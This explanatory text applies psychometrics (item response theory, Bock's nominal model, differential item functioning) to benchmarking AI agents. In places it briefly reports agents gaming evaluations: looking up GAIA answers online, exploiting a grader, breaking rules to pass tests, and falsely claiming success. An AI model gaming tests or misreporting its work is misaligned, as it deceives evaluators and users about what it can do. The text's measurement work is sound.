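Cheating can distort reliability scores too. Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers to GAIA tasks during the tests, and in many cases had gone straight to copies online. An agent that always looks up the answer will pass every time and appear perfectly consistent. The researchers have since blocked the routes they found.

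Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. They also accept consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that helps people brainstorm, for example, should give different answers each time.

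Another objection is that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, since a perfect agent is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which they don't expect agents based on language models to reach. If failures occur at random, even an agent that passes 99% of tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

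## Item response theory applied to agents

An agent that passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks rarely has an 80% chance of passing each one. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring exams, estimates each agent's chance of passing each task. It uses the same table of passes and failures that produces the accuracy score, and it can show when that score is a fair summary of an agent's ability. However, it often needs results from more agents than have been tested on a benchmark, and it usually models only whether an agent fails.

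### From the response table to a model

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent a latent ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*. The probability of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.72. An agent passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher, and 27% of the time when its ability is one point lower.

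Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a program searches for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Agents with more passes get higher abilities, and items with fewer passes get higher difficulties. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. An ability of 2 is therefore not twice an ability of 1. The difference between two abilities does have a meaning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, shows that the difficulty cancels out when one compares two agents' odds on the same item, so an agent one point above another has 2.7 times its odds of passing any item, easy or hard.

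The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, *a*:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

For an agent with an ability of 1 and an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the exponent is −1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22. The probability of a pass is 1 ÷ 1.22, or 0.82. Changing the discrimination changes how far apart two agents are on the same item:

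| Discrimination (difficulty 0) | Agent with ability −1 | Agent with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

"Ability" is a technical term here, which Takayama and Shimizu (2026) define in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* as performance within a specified benchmark and test procedure. They warn against interpreting it as general intelligence.

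### When accuracy loses nothing

Under the Rasch model, the accuracy score contains everything the response table can reveal about an agent's ability, provided that all agents attempt the same items. To see why, multiply together the probabilities of an agent's passes and failures. The result is:

exp(θ × number of passes) × exp(−total difficulty of the items passed) ÷ product of (1 + exp(θ − *b*)) over all items

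The ability θ appears with the number of passes but never with which items were passed, so two agents with the same number of passes get the same estimated ability. Agents A and B in the first table of passes and failures each passed four of five items, so their estimates are equal even if B failed a much easier item than A did. B also passed the hard item that A failed, and under this model the two differences cancel exactly.

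According to Stanford AIMS Lab, among models in which the chance of a pass depends only on ability minus difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the number of passes contains all the information the results give about ability. A developer who treats accuracy as a complete measure of ability therefore implicitly assumes the Rasch model.

In the two-parameter model, the number of passes gives way to a weighted sum, in which each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Suppose three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, and all have a difficulty of 0. Two agents each pass two of them:

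| Items passed | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminations 0.5 and 1 | 67% | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| Discriminations 1 and 2 | 67% | 3 | 1.35 |

A weak agent passes the item with a discrimination of 0.5 nearly as often as a strong one does, so passing it is poor evidence of ability.

Discrimination varies a lot in practice. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter model to results from 6,544 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. A question with zero discrimination adds nothing to the estimate of ability, but it counts as much as any other in the accuracy score.

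These weights usually change the order of the models less than one might expect. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between two-parameter abilities and plain accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Accuracy works reasonably well for ranking models that differ clearly, but the order of two models with similar accuracy could easily depend on the weights.

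### Which items are informative

IRT also gives the amount of information that one attempt at an item provides about an agent's ability:

information = *a*²P(1 − P)

For a given discrimination, an item gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has an even chance of passing. If the agent is almost certain to pass, a pass barely changes the estimate of its ability. A failure would change the estimate considerably but hardly ever happens. Very hard items are also uninformative, because the agent is expected to fail and rarely passes.

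If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1 ÷ √(total information). For items with a discrimination of 1, the number needed to bring the standard error down to 0.2 is:

| Agent's chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

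This suggests a way to save money on testing agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the typical cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. It proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. Doing so removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the agents' rankings. The method doesn't work everywhere, because one scientific programming benchmark had only four tasks in that range.

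Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, likewise use information to choose a subset of software tasks. They first sort the tasks into bands of difficulty, because choosing by information alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar. With 10% of the tasks, they predicted agents' pass rates on the full set to within about four percentage points on average.

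Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the agent's results so far. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, which uses the information formula to do this for language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on several safety benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a model's score.

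These methods are good for ranking agents but poor for finding rare failures. An agent that deletes a database once in a thousand routine tasks will probably do it on a task that nearly every agent passes, and a short test leaves such tasks out. A developer could sensibly use a short test for the leaderboard and use the runs saved to repeat routine tasks many times.

Repeating a benchmark can't make up for missing items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that if a benchmark has a gap in its range of difficulty, a model can improve on tasks within that gap without changing its score, however many times the benchmark is run.

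### Placing agents and tasks on one scale

A recent cybersecurity benchmark shows what the Rasch model can add to the evaluation of agents. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities planted in real open-source software. An agent gets the code and a description of the threats the software faces, but isn't told what the vulnerability is or where it occurs. A patch passes only if it blocks the attacks and the software still works. Eleven agents each attempted 250 tasks four times, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the time.

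Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the number of passes out of four. Every agent attempted every task equally often, so the estimated abilities necessarily rank the agents in the same order as their pass rates. The model adds a single scale for both agents and tasks. On a task of median difficulty, it predicts a 77% chance of success for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the remaining five.

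The leading group's odds of passing the median task are about 4.6 times those of the lowest group, and under the Rasch model that ratio is the same for every task. On a task that the lowest group passes 10% of the time, the leading group should therefore pass about 34% of the time.

The model places 66 of the 250 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent (95% interval 48 to 78), which means that the agent is likely to fail each of them more often than it passes. No agent solved 20 of the 250 tasks even once, so about 46 of the 66 were solved at least once. The 20 are still solvable, because every task has a reference patch that passes.

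A 50% chance of success is also a very low standard for unsupervised work. Under the Rasch model, an agent's ability must be 2.2 points above a task's difficulty to pass 90% of the time, and 4.6 points above to pass 99% of the time. A security team could use the same fitted scale to count the tasks an agent would pass at the team's required success rate, though estimates near 99% would depend heavily on whether the model's curve has the right shape.

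### Assumptions that agent tasks break

The one-dimensional Rasch and two-parameter models describe each agent's ability with a single number. If one agent is better at cryptography and another at memory errors, that number can't capture the difference. On CWE-bench, the leading agent changes with the programming language and the type of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus never did.

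Some of that difference is luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail it four times in a row 24% of the time. But the number of tasks with mixed results is another sign that the Rasch model may fit poorly. The model gives every agent a curve of the same steepness, so agents of similar ability should have mixed results on a similar number of tasks. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks and Opus on 66, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

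Ndzomga found that results on different tasks are only weakly correlated. Average correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across eight agent benchmarks. This is weak evidence against a single ability, because single attempts are so noisy that even a perfect Rasch model would produce weak correlations. If agents' abilities have a standard deviation of one point and every task is of average difficulty, the expected correlation is only about 0.17. A better check is to run each agent many times on the same tasks and see whether their ranking really reverses between tasks. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, researchers can do this with AI systems but not with people, who remember the questions.

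The models also assume that, among agents of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. Agent tasks often share a code repository, a tool or a grader, which can break this assumption. If a faulty tool makes an agent fail ten tasks, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore reduces the total information from a set of items to allow for this overlap. Shared exploits have the same effect on passes, so the last 34 problems that Google DeepMind's agents cleared by exploiting the grader weren't 34 separate signs of ability.

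Item response theory also assumes that a more able agent is always more likely to pass an item. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a better solution than the one the grader checked for, and a weaker agent might have passed. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could pass all the tests only by breaking a rule, so an able and honest agent would fail. Weak agents may also do better on tests of whether they stay within limits, as in ScopeBench. An item that strong agents fail more often than weak ones has a negative discrimination, which many fitting programs don't allow. They give the item a value near zero, which effectively removes it from the estimate of ability and hides the fact that strong agents do worse on it.

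An agent's ability depends on both its model and its harness. *Agent psychometrics* (Kryvosheieva, Hariharan and Fried, 2026) splits the ability of coding agents into a part for the language model and a part for the harness, which could help a developer decide which of the two to improve. This separation would be harder to make on CWE-bench, where the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran only in their own developer's harness.

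### How many agents it takes

Exams have traditionally had thousands of test-takers, enough for psychometricians to estimate each question's properties precisely. Agent benchmarks have far fewer. The four software benchmarks Duan and colleagues used had between 14 and 70 agents each, and CWE-bench had 11.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, simulated response tables under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four methods of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't, because several developers may release similarly strong models while older models lag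 behind.

The number of agents needed depends on the IRT model. According to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the usual recommendation for the two-parameter model is at least 200. The same paper fitted that model to 15 language models and got abilities ranging from −15.9 to 11.1, a sign that there was too little data to estimate them reliably. The simpler Rasch model produced a stable fit and ranked the language models in the same order as before. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used IRT to estimate how similar items were to each other, then compared the estimates from different subsets of 18 models. The correlation between subsets was as high as 0.92 on one benchmark and as low as 0.30 on another.

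Sun and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that 12 models are enough for stable Rasch difficulties if the models range widely in ability and attempt each item up to 32 times. They checked this by leaving out one model at a time and refitting. This test is useful but fairly lenient, because any two refits share at least ten models. It can't show whether the same items would be difficult for a new generation of models.

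Running each agent more times only partly substitutes for testing more agents. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeating a fixed model reduces noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. In their simulations, the error in an item's estimated properties shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

If every agent has an even chance on a task and each agent's ability is known exactly, one attempt by each of 11 agents estimates the task's difficulty with a standard error of about 0.6 points. One attempt by each of 200 agents would reduce the error to about 0.14. Four attempts by each of the 11 agents would reduce it to about 0.3, but only if the agents' results differ from the model's predictions by chance alone. If GPT-6 Astra has a weakness specific to the task, repeated runs will measure that weakness precisely but won't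 show how difficult the task is for other agents.

With a dozen or so agents, the Rasch model is therefore the safer choice, even though it assumes that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally well, which is probably wrong. Its broad results, such as the three groups on CWE-bench, are more reliable than its difficulty estimate for any one task.

### What "capability" means

Choosing a measurement model also means choosing a definition of capability, and Jo and Wilson compare several. In classical test theory, which underlies the ordinary accuracy score, capability is average performance on questions like those in the test. In IRT, it is an unobserved trait that affects how likely an agent is to pass an item. Other models replace the single trait with a list of skills, and may assume that an agent needs all of the relevant skills to pass an item.

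Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to seven open language models on eight tasks. Accuracy and IRT ranked the models similarly, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks had a higher IRT ability on the one with harder questions. The estimates from two skill-based theories differed more sharply. One gave much higher estimates of social reasoning skills because under that theory the same wrong answers could be due to a lack of world knowledge.

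Psychometricians also disagree about what to do with items that don't fit the model. Followers of Rasch treat his model as a standard that a good test should meet, and remove the items that don't fit. Others keep the items and choose a more flexible model. The second approach seems better for studying agents' failures, because an item that strong agents unexpectedly fail may be the most important one in the benchmark.

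Jo and Wilson also discuss the views that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need only be quick and consistent enough to guide development, and that benchmarks should mainly predict real-world results. They reply that developers who use a score to claim progress still have to know what it means. That is fair, but for risk, prediction has to come first, because a score for a well-defined ability is of limited use to a hospital or bank if it doesn't predict how often the agent will fail there.

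### The likelihood of failure and its kind

Even an IRT model that fits perfectly would leave out much of what determines harm. On CWE-bench, an attempt gets a 0 if the patch leaves the software open to attack, if the patch blocks the attack but breaks the software, or if the model's provider declines the request, for example because of a safety filter. A broken program or a refusal is usually easy to notice, but a patch that leaves the software open to attack is likely to be a silent failure.

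The Rasch model counts all three results as equal evidence of low ability. This may affect the ranking, because an agent whose provider often declines security work will appear less able than it is. The pass rates can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's consistent failure on some tasks comes from refusals.

In a calculation of expected harm, IRT can supply the failure rate for each task, 1 − P, but not how often each kind of failure occurs or how severe it is. In a Rasch model, two agents of equal ability have the same predicted failure rate on any given task, even if one usually refuses the work and the other usually submits a patch that doesn't fix the vulnerability. Duan and colleagues similarly object that pass-fail models discard the record of what an agent tried and where it went wrong. Their method uses summaries of those records to improve its estimates, but it still predicts only whether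 an agent will pass. Estimating the chance of each kind of failure requires a model with more than two outcomes.

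## Modelling which kind of failure occurs

The nominal response model gives a separate probability to each outcome, such as a success, a visible stall or a silent wrong result. It can show how the mix of failures changes with ability, and whether expected harm can rise along with accuracy. Researchers have recently applied it to language models' answers on multiple-choice tests, but no published study appears to have fitted it to the outcomes of agent runs.

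### Bock's model

Bock proposed the model for multiple-choice tests in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability* (1972). The wrong options on such a test are called distractors, and weak students may prefer different distractors than fairly good students do. On twenty vocabulary questions, Bock found that accounting for which distractor people chose made ability estimates much more precise for those below median ability. It made little difference for those above the median, probably because they made few mistakes.

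The model gives each outcome *k* a score that depends on ability, *a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ. The slope *a*ₖ sets how fast the outcome gains on the others as ability rises, and *c*ₖ sets how common it is at an ability of zero. The probability of the outcome is:

P(*k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) ÷ sum of exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ) over all outcomes *j*

Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities, so we can set any one outcome's score to 0. With two outcomes, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model, as *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) points out. With more outcomes, the parameters are hard to interpret individually, and *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* recommends looking at the resulting probabilities instead.

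The nominal model suits agents because it doesn't require the outcomes to have an order. It's unclear whether a silent wrong result or a stall is closer to success. A silent wrong result may take more skill to produce, but it's worse for the user. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that reordering the outcomes doesn't change the nominal model.

Some benchmarks already record how runs fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. The weakest agents' runs mostly end in timeouts. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on engineering software. Most failed runs either hit the turn limit or ended with the agent declaring a faulty design complete.

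### A three-outcome example

Suppose a stall has a score of 0, a silent wrong result has a score of θ, and a success has a score of 2θ − 1. For an agent with an ability of 1, the scores are 0, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 6.44. The agent therefore succeeds 42% of the time (2.72 ÷ 6.44), returns a silent wrong result equally often, and stalls 16% of the time. The last column below is expected harm, with a severity of 1 for a stall and 10 for a silent wrong result:

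| Ability θ | Success | Stall | Silent wrong result | Silent share of failures | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 0 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 50% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 73% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 71% | 4% | 26% | 88% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.6% | 12% | 95% | 1.2 |

As ability rises from −2 to 0, accuracy climbs from 0.6% to 16% and expected harm more than doubles, because many stalls turn into silent wrong results. Expected harm peaks at about 4.8, when accuracy is 24%, and then falls as successes replace silent failures. The share of failures that are silent keeps rising even after silent failures become rarer, so it's a poor guide to harm here.

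These parameters are invented, and other values give no hump. If the score of a silent wrong result were 0 at every ability, half of all failures would always be silent, and harm would fall steadily from 5.5 at an ability of −2 to 0.07 at 3. The following formula gives the direction of change at any ability:

change in expected harm per point of ability = Σ P(*k*) × severity of *k* × (*a*ₖ − average slope)

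The average slope weights each outcome by its current probability. Harm rises if the severe failures that are becoming more common outweigh the milder ones that are becoming rarer. A success has zero severity, so it affects the result only by raising the average slope. That effect is small while successes are rare, which is why harm in the example peaks at low accuracy. A developer who compared only agents that pass more than 24% of tasks would see harm fall as accuracy rises.

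The spreadsheet study by Chen and colleagues allows a rough check of whether real agents show a hump. If we count a failed run as silent whenever it finished, which gives an upper estimate, expected harm with the same severities is 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.6 for GPT-5 mini and 2.8 for GPT-5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 61% across these models, a rise that would cut harm from 4.4 to 3.3 in the invented example. The real figures show neither a hump nor a fall, though three models are far too few to draw a curve.

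### Where failure regimes meet

In this model, the boundary between two failure regimes is the ability at which the curves for two failure modes cross. They cross where the two scores are equal:

θ at the crossing = (*c* of stall − *c* of silent) ÷ (*a* of silent − *a* of stall)

In the example, the crossing is at an ability of 0, but the change is gradual. The silent share of failures rises from 27% at an ability of −1 to 73% at 1. With more than two failure modes, one can overtake another without accounting for most failures, so a crossing doesn't always begin a new regime. In the spreadsheet study, finished but wrong runs overtook unfinished ones between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini.

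Where the boundary falls also depends on the test. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the usual time, few timeouts remained except among the smallest models. A longer limit thus moves the boundary to a lower ability, so two laboratories with different limits could place the same agent in different regimes. The harness may also matter. Timeouts made up 18% of failures in Google's Gemini CLI and 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two ran different models.

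Strong agents don't always stall less than weak ones. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faults in a running service, the two GPT-6 models were the ones that tended to run out of time. In a quarter to a third of their failures, they never declared the repair finished. A statistical model fitted to those results might need a different slope for stalls than one fitted to results from spreadsheet tasks.

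### Different failures at equal ability

Two groups of agents can pass equally often and still fail differently. Psychometricians call this differential distractor functioning, which Hladká and Martinková (2020), in *difNLR*, define as when people of the same ability but from different groups tend to choose different wrong options, or distractors. Matching on ability is essential because strong and weak test-takers often choose different distractors. Without it, someone comparing a strong family of models with a weak one could mistake an effect of ability for an effect of family.

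Kato, Moen and Thurlow (2007), in *Examining DIF, DDF, and Omit Rate by Discrete Disability Categories*, analysed the results of a school reading exam. They first fitted curves in which a student's chance of choosing each option depended only on ability. They then let the curves differ between students with and without a given disability, and checked whether this improved the fit. With about 57,000 students in one grade, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so they also set a minimum size for the differences. In that grade, 28 of the 46 questions showed a significant difference for students with emotional or behavioural disorders, but none of these differences reached the minimum.

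For agents, the groups could be two developers' models and the wrong options could be failure modes. Suppose one developer's agents behave as in the table at an ability of 1, and the other's have the same rates except that those for stalls and silent wrong results are swapped. Both pass 42% of tasks, so comparing pass rates would show no difference, but expected harm is 4.4 for the first developer's agents and 2.0 for the second's.

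Real agents sometimes differ even more in how they fail. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, found that OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet ran out of budget in 85% and 95% of theirs. The comparison doesn't control for ability, but ability alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The kind of failure also affects which remedy to choose. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned 14% of Opus's failures into successes, whereas making Codex persist did the same for 10% to 15% of the runs in which it had given up.

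No published study appears to have fully tested language models or agents for differential distractor functioning. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) comes close. It tested 17 models on 896 questions about social reasoning, each with one distractor written by a person and two written by one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The human distractor accounted for 21.0% of the errors by Qwen-family models and 22.9% of the errors by other models. That difference is small, and the comparison doesn't match the models on ability.

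### Results on language models

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of Bock's model on language models. They fitted an extended version to 189 models' answers to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. On average, taking into account which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the information a question gave about the model's ability. Wrong answers alone ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full data did (a rank correlation of 0.94).

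Bock's original version did less well. Fei and colleagues found that its ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a leaderboard based on human preferences, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. The correlation reached 0.92 only after they allowed for three tendencies that have little to do with ability. Some models spread their probability across the options more evenly than others, some pick certain answer positions more often, and models may guess when a question is too hard for them.

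Agents' habits could distort the estimates in the same way. The model estimates ability from the sum of the slopes of an agent's outcomes. In the invented example, each success adds two points, each silent wrong result adds one and a stall adds none. An agent that passes 40 of 100 identical tasks therefore has an estimated ability of 0.1 if it stalls on the other 60, and 1.3 if it returns silent wrong results on them. Stalling lowers the estimate even if the agent stopped because it correctly detected that it couldn't do them. For comparisons between agents, it would be safer to estimate ability from passes and failures alone and model the kind of failure separately.

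### Labels, parameters and agents

The statistical model requires exactly one outcome per run, but a run can fail in several ways at once. In BACKDROP, the benchmark of everyday hazards described in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B falsely claimed success in 69% of runs with all the hazards and mishandled an ambiguous error in 63%, so at least 32% of those runs had both failures. A timeout is also not always a failure. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs that were graded had passed.

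Researchers can give each failure a single label by applying rules in a fixed order, but the order affects the result. In *Incident-Arena*, 756 of the 1,948 failures met the rule for declaring a repair finished too early, but only 466 received that label because the other 290 met an earlier rule. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) tried two orders on 2,100 failures. Limited capability was the smallest class under one order, at 17.3%, and the second largest under the other, at 24.3%. Labelling errors also affect the result, since even trained annotators often disagree about how a run failed.

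The model also has more parameters to estimate. With three outcomes, each task needs two slopes and two intercepts, while the Rasch model needs only a difficulty. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (2024) applied Bock's model to a physics test with 361 response options and put the minimum at 7,220 sets of student answers, which is ten for each parameter at two parameters per option. By the same rule, a benchmark with 250 tasks and three outcomes would need 15,000 sets. The cybersecurity benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, which is that size, has 44 sets.

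Fei and colleagues got useful estimates from as few as five language models, but they had each model's probability for every option, whereas a single agent run gives only one outcome. Human test data can't make up for the missing information. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared people with simulated students on 502 reading questions. How strongly a distractor separated weaker from stronger people was almost unrelated to how strongly it separated weaker from stronger simulated students (a correlation of 0.09). A more practical option is to assume that all tasks share the same two slopes, which leaves two other parameters to estimate for each task.

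### When outcomes compete

Bock's model assumes that the relative odds of two outcomes don't depend on the other possible outcomes. In the example, the odds of a silent wrong result against a stall are always exp(θ), whatever the score for success. Suppose a developer lets the agent ask a person for help, and an agent with an ability of 1 does so in 20% of runs. The model predicts that every other outcome becomes a fifth less likely, so successes fall from 42% to 34%. In practice, an agent might ask mainly when it would otherwise have guessed, and then silent wrong results would fall much more than successes.

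Chen and colleagues' results suggest that when one outcome becomes more common, the others may not fall in proportion. The manager that splits up the task turned many silent failures into visible ones but barely changed the number of passes. Longer time limits would test the assumption more directly. If it holds, removing timeouts should leave the ratio of successes to wrong results unchanged for each agent and task.

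A nested logit model relaxes part of the assumption. As *How Much g Is in the Distractor* explains, it first models whether the test-taker solves the item, then uses Bock's model to predict which wrong option they choose if they don't. Adding a new kind of failure then doesn't change the predicted success rate, but it still lowers the predicted rates of the other failures by the same proportion.

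*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) goes further by splitting each recorded outcome into several unobserved reasons. A timeout, for example, could come from an agent that repeats a useless command or from one that is slowly working towards a correct answer. As ability rises, the first reason might become less common and the second more common, which a single slope can't represent. However, researchers have to choose the number of reasons for each item, and the data can only partly identify those reasons. With a few dozen runs per task, reading the run records would probably distinguish the two kinds of timeout better than fitting this model.

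## Differential item functioning between groups of agents

Two agents of equal ability can have trouble with different tasks, such as payments for one and formatting for the other. Psychometricians look for such tasks by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (2003), from the American testing organisation ETS, defines DIF as a substantial difference in how people from different groups perform on a question when their knowledge and skill are approximately equal.

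DIF works well for comparing developers, harnesses or languages, but not for comparing weak agents with strong ones unless researchers match the agents on something other than ability on the same benchmark. Researchers have found plenty of DIF in question benchmarks for language models, but no published study appears to have tested agent tasks for it item by item.

### Comparing agents of equal ability

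Two groups of agents can score differently on an item without differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose low-ability agents pass an item 30% of the time and high-ability agents 70%, whichever group they belong to. If group R has 20 low-ability agents and 180 high-ability ones, and group F has the reverse, then R passes the item 66% of the time and F 34%. Agents of equal ability do equally well in both groups, so the gap of 32 percentage points comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of ability.

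The general condition is measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, define for a measured trait such as ability:

probability of a response, given the trait and the group = probability of that response, given the trait

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if, once we know an agent's ability, learning which group it belongs to still changes our prediction for that item. Sühr and colleagues argue that comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, and that we can't assume it even between two language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer that trains its model on legal questions could raise the model's score without improving its general ability.

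Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes DIF as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an item to be biased, because the item may reflect a real difference in skill.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

One standard test uses logistic regression, which models the log odds of passing an item:

log odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

Here θ is ability, and G is 0 for agents in group R and 1 for agents in group F. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, only ability matters and the item has no DIF. If β₂ is nonzero and β₃ is zero, the item has uniform DIF, and one group has the same advantage in log odds at every ability. If β₃ is nonzero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the advantage changes with ability. In the two-parameter model, uniform DIF corresponds to a difference in the item's difficulty between the groups, and non-uniform DIF to a difference in its discrimination.

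A non-uniform advantage can switch from one group to the other as ability rises. Suppose β₀ and β₂ are 0, and β₁ and β₃ are both 1. At an ability of −1, group R passes 27% of the time and group F 12%. At an ability of 1, R passes 73% of the time and F 88%. If the groups were two developers' models, someone who compared only the small models would wrongly conclude that R's large models also pass more often than F's.

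To run the test, a researcher fits the equation with ability alone, then adds the group term and the interaction, and checks whether the fit improves more than chance would explain.

### A worked case

The Mantel–Haenszel method needs no fitted curve. It divides the test-takers into strata of similar ability and compares the two groups within each stratum. Suppose 400 agents attempt one item:

| Stratum | R passes | R fails | F passes | F fails |
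|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High ability | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The method combines the strata into a common odds ratio, where *n* is the number of agents in a stratum:

common odds ratio = Σ (R passes × F fails ÷ *n*) ÷ Σ (F passes × R fails ÷ *n*)

In the low stratum, the two terms are 40 × 80 ÷ 200 = 16 and 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6. The high stratum also gives 16 and 6. The ratio is therefore 32 ÷ 12, or 2.67, so the odds of passing are 2.67 times as high for an agent in group R as for an equally able agent in group F. The odds ratio is also 2.67 within each stratum, so this is uniform DIF. If group R had the advantage in one stratum and group F in the other, the differences could cancel out and the method could miss them.

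The testing industry converts the ratio to an index:

index = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio)

The index for this item is about −2.3, and the negative sign means that the item favours group R. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual rule for interpreting the index. DIF is large if the index's absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and negligible if that value is below 1 or the index is not significantly different from zero. The standard error is about 0.54, so 2.3 is more than two standard errors above 1 and the DIF is large.

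Overall pass rates could show the opposite pattern. If 180 of group R's 200 agents were in the low stratum and 180 of group F's 200 were in the high one, and the pass rates within each stratum stayed the same, R would pass 44% of the time and F 56%. The item would look easier for F even though it is harder for F at any ability level.

According to Maeda and Lu, the method needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test-takers in each group for each item. With a tenth as many agents and the same pass rates, the index would still be −2.3, but its standard error would be about 1.7 and the rule would class the DIF as negligible.

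### Why "weak" and "strong" can't be the groups

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares agents of equal ability from different groups. It can't show whether weak and strong agents fail in different ways if the same benchmark scores are used both to group the agents and to measure their ability, because no weak agent would then have the same ability as a strong one.

The formulas also fail if every agent below some score is "weak" and every agent above it is "strong", because each narrow stratum then contains agents from only one group. Every term in the common odds ratio multiplies a count from one group by a count from the other, so every term is zero and the ratio is 0 ÷ 0. Logistic regression might still produce a number for β₂, but it would measure a jump in the item's curve at the dividing line rather than a difference between equally able agents.

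Weak and strong agents can fail different tasks without any DIF. Under the Rasch model, weak agents fail both easy and hard tasks while strong agents fail mostly hard ones, even though each item has the same difficulty for every agent.

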